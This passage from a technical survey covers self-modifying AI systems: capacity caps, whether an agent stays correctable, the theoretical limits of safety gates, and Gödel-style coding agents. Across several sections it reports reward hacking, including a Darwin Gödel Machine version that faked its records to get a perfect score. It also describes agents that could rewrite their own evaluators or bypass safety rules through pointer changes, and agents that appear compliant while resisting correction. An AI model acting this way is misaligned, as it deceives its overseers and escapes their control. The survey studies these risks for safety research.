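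The agent may also stop too early. The revised paper guarantees a final risk close to the best in the family where the agent stops, but that family's best may be far from the best in the reference family. If progress requires two changes and the first brings no benefit alone, the rule rejects the first and the agent never gets to the second.

### Testing the rule

The earlier version of the paper reports two small experiments on synthetic data. In the first, an agent raised the degree of a polynomial model step by step, up to 30. It had 150 training and 60 validation examples, with 35% of the labels flipped at random. The experiment used five random seeds. An agent that accepted every increase that didn't raise its training loss ended with an error of 0.409 on 1,000 test examples. The agent with the Two-Gate rule ended at 0.350, about the lowest error possible with so many flipped labels.

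This comparison doesn't show that the cap was useful, because the first agent lacked a validation check as well as a cap. The cap was 31, so if capacity means the degree plus one, the cap excluded none of the polynomials. The validation set was too small for the theorem. If the experimenters' constant of 0.10 multiplies the formula for ε, they used an ε of about 0.075. With 60 examples, chance typically moves the measured error of even a single predictor by about 0.06.

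The second experiment kept the family fixed and varied only how long the agent trained. One agent stopped when the sum of its step sizes reached 2.5, while the other continued for 50,000 steps and ended with a larger gap between its test loss and its training loss. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average gap that depends on the sum of step sizes. But the proof assumes that replacing one training example would not change the step schedule. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that revises its training method based on its results on the training data, which is one of the more natural kinds of self-modification.

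### Who may change the gate

The guarantee holds only if the agent can't weaken the rule. An agent that could raise K by one with each change would pass the capacity check every time, and its reachable family would have infinite capacity again. Wang and colleagues therefore require either that the gate never changes, or that every permitted change to it keeps the agent inside the same capped family. The first option makes the gate a protected part, while the second makes the cap a preserved property and lets the agent rewrite all the code that enforces it.

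Under the second option, something must check that each new gate preserves the cap, and no general procedure can do this for arbitrary code. If the agent can also rewrite the checker, changes to the checker need checking too. Wang and colleagues do not resolve this regress. The Gödel machine has a similar problem when it has to approve a new proof searcher.

### What losing the guarantee means

The theorem assumes that the training and validation examples come independently from one fixed distribution, but an agent that acts in the world partly determines what it will see next. A delivery robot that learns to cross roads will meet traffic that was absent from its validation set. The change may pass both gates and still make the robot worse in the situations it now gets into. Holding K fixed doesn't help, because the distribution has changed.

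The assumption about distributions errs in the other direction, because learnability requires success on every distribution, including ones that nobody will ever meet. An agent can therefore lose the guarantee and still learn well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does much better than these worst-case limits suggest. In the earlier version, they reply that an agent which expands its capacity over hundreds of changes accumulates a risk that this better performance can't offset. That may be true, but the theorem shows only that some bad distribution exists, and their experiment, with a maximum degree of 30, is too short to test the claim.

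A weaker guarantee can hold even when capacity is infinite. In *nonuniform* learning, the number of examples needed may depend on which predictor the learner is trying to match. According to the NTUA lecture slides *Nonuniform Learnability* (2018), a family is learnable in this sense exactly when it is a countable union (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) of families that are learnable in the ordinary sense. Polynomials of all degrees qualify, because each degree has finite capacity.

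One way to learn them is to minimise the measured error plus a penalty for capacity. With enough examples, an agent that did this on the data with 10% wrong labels would get its risk as close to 0.10 as we like. But we couldn't say in advance how many examples it needed unless we knew that a polynomial of degree 1 was good enough. This agent's capacity has no cap, but it still relies on a fixed rule, the penalty. If it could replace the penalty with a bonus, it would go back to fitting every wrong label.

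### Whether the agent can still be corrected

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply the argument to the safety of agents. They call an agent *teachable* if it can still take in corrections from people after any permitted sequence of self-modifications. Tests of present behaviour don't establish that an agent is teachable, because it could pass them all while becoming harder to correct.

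Their statistical argument depends on how the agent's capacity compares with the number of corrections it receives. If capacity is too large relative to that number, the agent can treat each correction as an exception. For example, a high-degree polynomial can fit ten corrections by bending near those points, leaving its answers elsewhere almost unchanged. The agent would then appear to comply without learning the general lesson.

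A cap on capacity removes only this danger. An agent that reduced itself to a single predictor would have a capacity of 0. It would satisfy the learnability theorem, because it would always find the best predictor in its family, but no correction could change it. Wang and colleagues recognise that an agent can also lose teachability by shrinking what it can represent or by giving corrections less weight. They therefore propose a minimum as well, with a gate that rejects any change that would leave the agent too hard to correct. They also suggest reserving some capacity for corrections, so that the agent can't use it to pursue other rewards. As in the earlier paper, the gate has to be outside the agent's control or subject to the same restrictions as the changes it checks.

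The evidence so far comes from a small synthetic test, which Wang and colleagues present only as an illustration. They trained one classifier until its step sizes summed to a fixed total, and another to more than twice that total. Both were about 92% accurate, but the gap between test and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. They then gave both the same limited correction and measured how much accuracy improved on related examples left out of the correction. The gain was 0.0050 for the first classifier and 0.0044 for the second. The reported spread in each gain is more than 0.003, several times the difference between them, so the test gives little evidence that longer training made the classifier harder to correct. Neither classifier chose its own training method, so the test also doesn't show whether an agent would make itself less teachable if it could.

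## Tests that accept or reject each self-modification

A *gate* is a procedure that accepts or rejects each self-modification a system proposes. The Gödel machine uses a proof checker as its gate, the Two-Gate rule compares error rates under a cap on capacity, and many software projects use test suites. If a gate accepted only changes that keep behaviour within limits, everything except the gate could change freely.

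### A program that defeats any perfect gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automatic gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. Their gate takes the current program p and a candidate q, and always finishes and outputs "accept" or "reject". It is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them.

Their first theorem states that no gate is both, even for a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on input 0. Otherwise it scores 0.

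To prove this, let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. For any gate, there is a program q that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own code, guarantees that q exists. Since the gate always finishes, q always outputs something. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete.

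This is close to *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend on what a program computes rather than on the details of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The same proof works if q behaves like a program without the property when the procedure answers yes, and like a program with it when the procedure answers no. "Never outputs a number above 10" is a property of this kind, so the theorem applies to bounded behaviour as well as to improvement.

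Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is close to Rice's theorem. They add a result about an easier task, in which the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals if the list contains any. A proposer can still defeat the gate by offering one program that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, and filling the rest of the list with copies of p.

### Rejecting some good changes

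A gate can be sound by rejecting every change, or complete by accepting every change. Keeping behaviour within limits requires only soundness, so the theorem does not rule out a gate that does this, provided it also rejects some harmless changes.

For instance, a gate could accept a program only if its last step replaces any output above 10 with 10. It would reject many harmless programs that lack this step, but it would never accept one that exceeds the limit. In some systems, a gate can avoid rejecting harmless modifications. In the four-state machine, it can read the entries for b, c and d in a proposed table and accept the table exactly when none of those states leads to a.

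A gate that checks proofs is sound if its axioms are, but for the simple score above it misses infinitely many improvements. To accept a change, it needs a proof that the current program never outputs 1, and some programs never output 1 only because they run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, we could list everything it accepts and add the exceptions to get a list of all the programs that score 0. Running all programs in parallel would list those that score 1. We could then find any program's score by waiting to see which list it appeared on, which Rice's theorem rules out.

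Adding randomness does not help. If a gate flipped coins and gave the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every candidate, we could simulate every sequence of flips and take the majority answer, and this would be a perfect gate without coins. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn about the gate from its decisions. The model includes only computable procedures, so the theorem does not settle whether human reviewers would do better.

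### Time limits

In practice, gates run each candidate for a limited time and consider a limited number of proposals. Moser and colleagues prove that such a gate can be both sound and complete for a time-limited score, in which a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The gate does this by trying every possibility, and it also needs a limit on the proposer's time to produce each candidate.

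The program q no longer defeats this gate. To run the gate, q has to simulate T steps of itself, so it can't finish within T steps. Its time-limited score is 0, and the gate rejects it. If q ran for longer, it would then output 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement by the original score. This is consistent with the first theorem, by which some gate decision must be wrong.

Repeated changes cause another problem. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but takes longer than the time limit on all of them. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another:

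| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The measured score rises with each of the five updates, so the gate accepts them all, but the true score falls from 10 to 5. No candidate refers to the gate or is designed to exploit it. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

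The loss in this example is limited because a task solved within the time limit is also solved without one, so the true score is never lower than the measured score. If the requirement is to solve at least three tasks, the gate guarantees it from the third update on.

Time limits on tests are more dangerous when the requirement is that something never happens, because passing the test doesn't guarantee anything about later behaviour. If a program must never output a number above 10, one that waits for T + 1 steps and then outputs 11 will still pass every T-step test.

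### Error rates over many changes

Many gates only estimate whether a change is good, so they sometimes make mistakes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint by a single author, asks whether such a gate can work indefinitely. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth modification if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that it accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

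- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, so the total risk is bounded.
- The sum of all the tₙ is infinite, so the gate never effectively stops accepting safe changes.

Scrivens calls the accepted changes improvements, although a change can be safe and useless.

The main theorem concerns gates that look at some features x of a modification and accept it if x lies in a region A. It assumes *overlap*, which means that any region of features where safe modifications can occur is also one where unsafe modifications can occur. Let L(x) be the probability density of x among safe modifications divided by its density among unsafe ones, and let 1_A be 1 inside A and 0 outside. If E is the average over unsafe modifications, then

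δ = E(1_A) and t = E(L · 1_A)

Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any number α greater than 1, it gives

t ≤ (E(L^α))^(1/α) · (E(1_A))^(1−1/α) = C · δ^(1−1/α)

where C depends on how well the features separate safe from unsafe modifications, but not on the gate. The inequality is useful only if C is finite.

Suppose x is a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for unsafe modifications and 1 for safe ones. With α = 3, C equals e, so t is at most e · δ^(2/3). If the designer sets δₙ = 1/n², then tₙ is at most e/n^(4/3), and these bounds add up to less than ten. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average, however long it ran. The same argument works whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1, provided C is finite for a large enough α.

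However, the result depends on the schedule. If δₙ = 1/(n(ln n)²), starting at n = 3, the total risk is still finite, but the bounds on tₙ sum to infinity. Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may then meet both conditions, and in the normal example it does. So overlap makes endless safe acceptance slow, but not always impossible.

### The figure of 87 acceptances

Scrivens also calculates the most a classifier can achieve in a fixed number of steps. In the normal example, the best gate accepts every modification whose x is above some threshold. If it accepts unsafe modifications with probability δ, it accepts safe ones with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + 1), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Each increase in risk at a given step gains less than the one before, so it is best to spread the risk evenly across the steps.

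With a million steps and a total risk of 1, δ is 10⁻⁶ at each step. Since Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁶) is about −4.753, the expected number of acceptances is

10⁶ · Φ(−4.753 + 1) ≈ 10⁶ · 0.0000872 ≈ 87

This agrees with Scrivens's figure of 87.2, which assumes that all the proposals are safe, while the total risk of 1 assumes that all are unsafe. If half are safe, the gate accepts about 44 safe changes and an average of 0.5 unsafe ones.

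The figure is very sensitive to the distance between the two means, rising to about 2,950 at a distance of 2 and about 40,000 at a distance of 3. Scrivens reports distances between 0.059 and 0.091 in three systems, which would allow fewer than two acceptances in a million steps.

A gate can often increase this distance by collecting more evidence about each change. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test on fresh examples. If, for example, the kth test has at most a 0.05/(k(k + 1)) probability of wrongly accepting a change, these limits add up to no more than 0.05. The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is therefore at most 5%, however many tests there are.

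The later tests are stricter, but the number of examples they need grows slowly. Suppose we want a 90% chance of accepting a change that improves the average score by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to a formula that Wu and colleagues derive, about 9,500 examples are enough for the first test and about 39,800 for the millionth. The total risk stays finite and the chance of accepting such a change doesn't fall. This is consistent with the inequality, because C rises as the evidence accumulates. Improvement still has to end, as it does under the Two-Gate rule, in this case after at most twenty gains of 0.05.

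Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful, because they consider it too cautious to limit the chance of any mistake. They tested their gate on question answering and programming against a simple gate that accepted any change with a higher validation score. On average, 45.59% of the changes accepted by the simple gate were inferior, compared with 2.78% for their gate. Their proof needs an assumption about how much reusing validation examples can bias the results.

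A limit on the share of accepted changes that are harmful doesn't bound the total harm. If the permitted share is 5% and the system accepts 1,000 changes, about fifty may be harmful. The guarantee also ignores losses smaller than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, it would allow a hundred successive losses of 0.009, which together would lower the score by 0.9.

Like the Two-Gate rule, these statistical tests rely on the distribution of examples staying fixed, but an edit can change it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a correction for this but does not prove that the combined method is safe.

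### Why a verifier escapes

Scrivens's alternative is a verifier that accepts only changes it can show to be safe. Suppose someone has checked a vehicle controller with parameters θ₀ on a list of scenarios, and the vehicle always stays at least a distance m from every obstacle. Suppose also that changing the parameters by a distance s moves the vehicle's path by at most Ls, for some known constant L. Then any controller whose parameters are less than m/L from θ₀ is safe in the same scenarios, so the verifier only has to measure the distance between the new parameters and θ₀.

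In an example with 240 parameters, L was 13.75 and the radius of this safe ball was 0.0208. All 200 changes tested inside it were safe, and the chance of accepting a safe change was an estimated 29%. The probability of accepting an unsafe change is zero at every step, so the total risk is zero. If the chance of accepting a safe change stays at 29%, the second condition holds too.

Scrivens attributes this success to the difference between classification and verification. But the verifier is also a yes-or-no rule applied to the parameters. Under the overlap assumption, any rule that never accepts an unsafe change (δ = 0) also never accepts a safe one (t = 0). The verifier avoids this limit because the ball around θ₀ contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, so the overlap assumption is false there. A classifier that used distance from θ₀ as a feature could make the same decisions.

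The important difference is therefore whether the gate can use a region that someone has shown to be safe. Scrivens calls overlap unavoidable in one place but accepts elsewhere that the theorem may not apply when designers restrict changes to a region verified in advance.

The verifier relies on θ₀ being safe, the list of scenarios being adequate and L being large enough. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five. All fifty changes tested inside the ball were safe, but this could happen even if 5% of such changes were unsafe. "Safe" here meant only that perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value.

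In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) reports that eighteen classifiers failed the two conditions, while the ball verifier accepted nothing unsafe. Scrivens says that the paper's experiment with a large language model tested the mechanism, not whether the definition of safety was adequate.

The ball also keeps the parameters within m/L of θ₀, no matter how many changes the verifier accepts. Scrivens calculates that for a model the size of Qwen-7B, this leaves room for only about two steps of fine-tuning. The verifier can therefore keep accepting changes forever, with bounded risk, while the system improves very little. To move the parameters further, someone has to verify a new centre.

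### Who guards the gate

These guarantees assume that the system can't tamper with the gate. Wu and colleagues use a "protected verification layer" that candidates cannot rewrite. It contains the evaluator, controls access to test data and records how much risk the system has used. Any change to this layer needs a separate justification.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such protection has to come from outside. They study programs that can rewrite all of their own code, including the evaluator that judges changes. According to their completeness theorem, any program text can be reached through a sequence of modifications that keeps every intermediate version working. As a corollary, a safety rule stored in the code can always be rewritten along some path. An internal evaluator may reject that rewrite, but some path also rewrites the evaluator.

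To replace the code that makes the modifications, the program first stores the new code as unused data, then changes the pointer that determines where execution starts, and finally overwrites the old code. An evaluator that checks only whether the text of the safety rule is still present is a weak safeguard, because it will allow a change to the pointer that leaves the text intact but means the program never executes it.

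But a system may never make a change that is reachable in this sense. In the model, a program's own modifier and evaluator determine its next version, so each program follows only one path. The proof replaces these with a modifier that works through all possible texts and an evaluator that accepts everything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter evaluator restricts the paths a system takes, although it doesn't change which programs are reachable in principle.

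Like the goals of Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents, a rule inside rewritable code can therefore survive indefinitely if every version judges its successor soundly. The corollary shows only that storing the rule in the code does not guarantee that it survives. A guarantee also requires an argument about which changes the system will accept. Rice's theorem implies that an evaluator that reliably blocks every dangerous change must, in general, also block some harmless ones.

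Zhang and colleagues conclude that people should hold a veto and keep the gate where the system cannot modify it. This protection would not correct mistakes in the gate itself. For example, a protected gate that tests each program for only T steps would still accept one that first misbehaves at step T + 1.

### The fixed part as whatever commutes with the update

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) defines algebraically what stays fixed when a system updates. The system's states are vectors, and its update is a linear map U. A map Y counts as fixed if it *commutes* with U (UY = YU), meaning that applying the two in either order gives the same result. Perrier calls such a map a *supplement*, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, and focuses mainly on projections. A projection Π keeps one part of the state and discards the rest, so applying it twice has the same effect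 as applying it once.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers, x and y, and Π keeps x and replaces y with 0. For a general update U, the matrices are:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| U | a, b | c, d |
| Π | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| UΠ | a, 0 | c, 0 |
| ΠU | a, b | 0, 0 |

The last two matrices are equal only if b and c are both zero. U and Π therefore commute exactly when neither x nor y affects how the other is updated. The division between x and y stays fixed, but their values may change.

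Having a fixed part in Perrier's sense neither guarantees bounded behaviour nor is necessary for it. If a = 2, d = 3 and b = c = 0, the update commutes with Π, but x doubles at every step. A quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), keeps every state at a constant distance from the origin, but the only projections that commute with it are the two trivial ones, which keep everything or nothing.

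Perrier's account is more informative about systems that modify their own tests. Let D be the map by which a system distinguishes its own features. If an update changes the test, then UD and DU differ, and Perrier proves that the difference usually carries over to any self-description built from D. For example, if the self-description is D², then

UD² − D²U = (UD − DU)D + D(UD − DU)

The two terms on the right can cancel. Suppose U swaps x and y, and D reverses the sign of y. Starting from (1, 2), applying D and then U gives (−2, 1), while applying U and then D gives (2, −1). But D² leaves every state unchanged, so it commutes with U even though D doesn't.

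Perrier concludes that a system that can alter its own tests has an identity only relative to something an outside observer treats as fixed. The algebra doesn't fully support this, because a projection may commute with both U and D even when U and D don't commute with each other. The swap example has no such projection apart from the trivial ones. But if we add a third number z that neither U nor D affects, the projection that keeps only z commutes with both. A system can therefore rewrite its tests and still have a fixed part, as long as neither the updates nor the tests mix that part with the rest.

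## Coding agents that edit their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model that writes and runs software, and ordinary code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The agent can edit that code too. Since 2025, researchers have let such agents rewrite themselves for a hundred or more rounds. These systems make each change and then test it, whereas the original Gödel machine needs a proof before each change.

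### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent that could run commands and view or overwrite files. Each round has four steps:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's test results and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal in a copy of its own code.
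4. The new version attempts the tests. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The gate in step 4 is loose, and scores matter mainly in step 1. There, a version's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. A childless version that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth of them has a weight of about 0.05. Once the better version has nine children, the two weights are almost equal. The search therefore keeps returning to versions it has neglected.

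The system ran for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects. The best version solved 50.0% of the tasks, while the starting agent solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. These are historical results from runs that used the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini.

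The Polyglot figures come from a sample of 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2% and the best version 30.7%, so the gain shrank from 24 percentage points to 16.5. The search had picked the version with the highest score on the sample, which partly rewards luck.

### Removing or replacing the fixed parts

The agent could change its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and working methods. For example, it learned to replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The language models, the step that proposes improvements, the selection rule, the upkeep of the archive and the benchmarks stayed fixed.

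The archive never discards a working version, so the best recorded score can't fall. But scores can fall within a line of descent, as they did twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or altered:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the highest-scoring version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
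| The starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, a harmful change stays in place and every later change builds on it. The system without an archive made no progress on Polyglot. In the third row, the starting agent made every modification, to test whether agents need to improve at modifying themselves. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, nearly two thirds of the complete system's gain. The complete system averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But the table gives only one figure for each altered system, and a ten-point difference on Polyglot is five tasks.

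In another test, the researchers replaced the language model after the search had ended. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best version solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the two agents solved 35.6% and 36.8% with the same model, so almost none of the improvement carried over. The Polyglot result gives little support to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements generalise across models.

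In a separate run, meant to stop agents from reporting actions they had not taken, one version earned a perfect score without solving the problem. The scoring function was fixed and hidden from the agents, but it read records produced by code the agents could edit. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. The designer of such a part would have to protect its inputs as well as its code.

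### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers hand-wrote the step that proposes improvements, and designed it specifically for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies the program. The meta agent can also rewrite itself, so one modification can change how the system makes the next. In Koch's terms, both the rule and the mechanism that changes it are now editable, but the criterion for judging changes is not.

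The language model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and the rule for picking parents stayed fixed throughout each main experiment. Zhang and colleagues accept that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", such as its hardware, and describe their work as moving that boundary outward.

They ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on test tasks over five runs:

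| System | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| The starting meta agent makes every modification | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on papers because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Guessing in the right format would score about 0.5, so the rise to 0.710 is less impressive than it looks. The advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant in either task. The results suggest that an editable improvement procedure can do about as well as one that people adapt to each task.

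A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the procedure itself improved. Meta agents from these runs, now kept fixed, produced graders for Olympiad mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the median gain in accuracy was 0.620, compared with zero for the original meta agent and 0.100 when only the task agent was transferred. Here too, the graders started at zero because of formatting, so part of the gain came from learning to answer in the right form.

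In a smaller experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for picking parents, which was random at the start. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the rule stayed random and 0.532 with the researchers' rule. These differences were not significant. In all five runs, the agents soon adopted a rule that favoured high-scoring versions but gave a bonus to those with few children.

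That rule is a variant of a standard method, and the same kind of language model proposed it each time. The model had probably learned the method in training. If so, the regularity depends on a part of the system that stayed fixed, although it looks emergent because no part of the design protected the rule.

### Replacing the evaluator

Some tasks have no ready-made test. A system that writes research papers, for instance, needs a reviewer to judge them, and a fixed AI reviewer may have faults that the system learns to exploit. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the reviewer change as well. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

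The system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the combined success of all their descendants instead of by their own scores. If a version solves six tasks out of ten and its descendants solve thirty out of ninety, their combined rate is 36%. A version with a lower score but better descendants can therefore be more likely to be chosen.

If the reviewer could change at any moment, a higher score might mean only that the reviewer had become more lenient. Iacob and colleagues therefore divide the search into *epochs*. Within an epoch, one fixed reviewer judges all the papers while the search develops candidate replacements. At the end of the epoch, a candidate takes over only if it does better than the current reviewer on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called the *anchor*. For paper reviewing, the anchor consists of real decisions to accept or reject papers.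 After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, so it never mixes two standards.

The replacement rule limits how much worse the reviewer can become. Let Q be a reviewer's true score on the anchor, and suppose that each estimate of Q is wrong by at most η. The new reviewer has the highest estimate, so

Q(new) ≥ estimate(new) − η ≥ estimate(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

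With η = 0.02, one replacement can lower the true score by at most 0.04. If the system makes new estimates at each boundary, these losses can add up, so five replacements could lower the score by up to 0.20. If it keeps using the same estimates, the estimated score never falls, so the total loss is at most 0.04 however many replacements it makes.

The epochs grow longer as the search goes on, which limits how many old evaluations the system has to repeat. If epochs end after 100, 200 and 400 evaluations, the system repeats at most 100 + 200 + 400 = 700, even if it has to redo every earlier evaluation each time. In general, if each epoch ends ρ times as late as the one before, the repeated work is at most ρ/(ρ − 1) times the total number of evaluations, or twice the total when ρ is 2.

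| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable | The agent's code | The agent's code and improvement procedure | The same, and the evaluators |
| Fixed for one epoch | | | The evaluator in use |
| Fixed for the whole run | Model, proposal step, selection rule, tests | Model, selection rule, tests | Model, anchor, scoring and search software |

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, the search added a changing code reviewer to the ordinary tests. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search with fixed evaluators. Both used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, which solved 68.8% without any search. The two search results are consistent with a test set of 28 tasks, in which case they would differ by two tasks. On Polyglot the difference was smaller, 71.7% against 69.9%, though the search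 with a changing reviewer used fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

There was no direct test for paper writing. A panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of papers from the writers that developed alongside changing reviewers, compared with 21.8% from the baseline. This is evidence that the papers appealed to AI judges other than those reviewers, but human readers might disagree.

### When the anchor isn't enough

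A reviewer can agree with every decision in the anchor and still misjudge papers unlike those in it, and the writers have an incentive to write such papers. Iacob and colleagues found that reviewers could be too lenient towards machine-written work, so they added a second criterion. Papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted went into a pool, and later reviewers earned credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human-written and machine-written papers.

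The pool changes what counts as a good reviewer, so the replacement criterion is no longer constant across epochs. Reviewers also get credit for rejecting every paper in the pool, including any that deserved acceptance. The score on the original anchor could fall while the combined score rose. The bias correction therefore weakens the simple guarantee.

The researchers also tried changing the tasks instead of the evaluator. A simulated robot learned to walk in the first epoch, and then they placed progressively larger obstacles in its path. The agents that wrote its reward functions then had to make it jump, a task they had not seen during the search. All five searches with changing tasks produced a jumping robot, compared with three of the five with fixed tasks. The average score rose from 0.306 to 0.365. Changing the tasks can therefore help, at least when people plan the changes and keep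 the final test separate.

### Drift in memory, tools, code and weights

A fixed test limits how far the measured score can fall before selection turns against a version. Behaviour that the test doesn't measure can change much more. Notes stored by the agents in one hyperagent run provide an example. They compare three versions that predicted decisions on papers:

| Version | Papers accepted | Accuracy |
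|---|---|---|
| 55 | 25% | 63% |
| 64 | 53% | 61% |
| 66 | 94% | 52% |

Between versions 55 and 64, the acceptance rate more than doubled while accuracy changed by only two points. A selection rule that considers only accuracy hardly distinguishes these versions, although they would be very different reviewers for a conference. By version 66 the agent was accepting almost everything, and the meta agent responded to the fall in accuracy by writing stricter instructions. In another case, it corrected a version that accepted 99% of papers, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. It could make these corrections because the researchers' labels had stayed fixed, so the errors could still be measured against them.

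An agent that edits its own code can also lose the ability to make further edits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new versions kept basic editing ability. If every change carried that risk and failures were not filtered out, a lineage would have about a 1 in 800 chance of surviving ten changes. The system therefore depends heavily on a simple, fixed check for editing ability to keep running.

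An agent can also drift without changing its code, because its stored memories become part of what the language model reads. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term *misevolution* for self-improvement that leads to unintended and sometimes harmful results. They found that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and that agents that created and reused their own tools introduced unintended security vulnerabilities. These problems affected even agents built on Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the strongest models of the time. The findings show that such drift occurs, but later models may be more or less prone to it.

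Some newer agents change their tools in the middle of a task. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which develops its own tools while solving a software problem. A gate that tests each version before use would miss such a tool unless it also checked changes made during the task.

None of the three Gödel-style systems changes the weights of its language model. Most evidence about changing weights comes from a different situation, in which people train successive models on text that earlier models produced. According to a review by Jiang Zhang and colleagues, these models gradually lose diversity, and even a small share of machine-written text can cause this. An agent that trained itself on its own output might suffer the same loss, but it might also filter that output with an outside test.

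According to the same review, language models that revise their answers without outside feedback often fail to correct their mistakes, and their performance frequently gets worse. This is the closest available evidence on the effect of removing the fixed test altogether, though these models changed only their answers and not the rules that produced them.

### How much a short run can reveal

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no harmful behaviour in the agents the system generated. But 80 rounds are too few to rule out rare harmful changes, even if the developers would have noticed every one. Scrivens's fifty tests on GPT-2 have the same limitation. If one change in 27 were harmful, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 80 rounds.

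Longer runs under the same conditions would detect rarer failures, but we would still learn little from them about a system that can replace both its model and its tests. Such a system may exploit flaws in a test that its old model never exploited, or adopt a new test that misses faults the old test would have caught. Experiments so far have mostly changed either the model or the tests while holding the other fixed. In hyperagent runs, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and the evaluator never changed. Developers who want further progress therefore have a reason to let the tasks and the evaluator change, even though keeping them fixed made the results interpretable.
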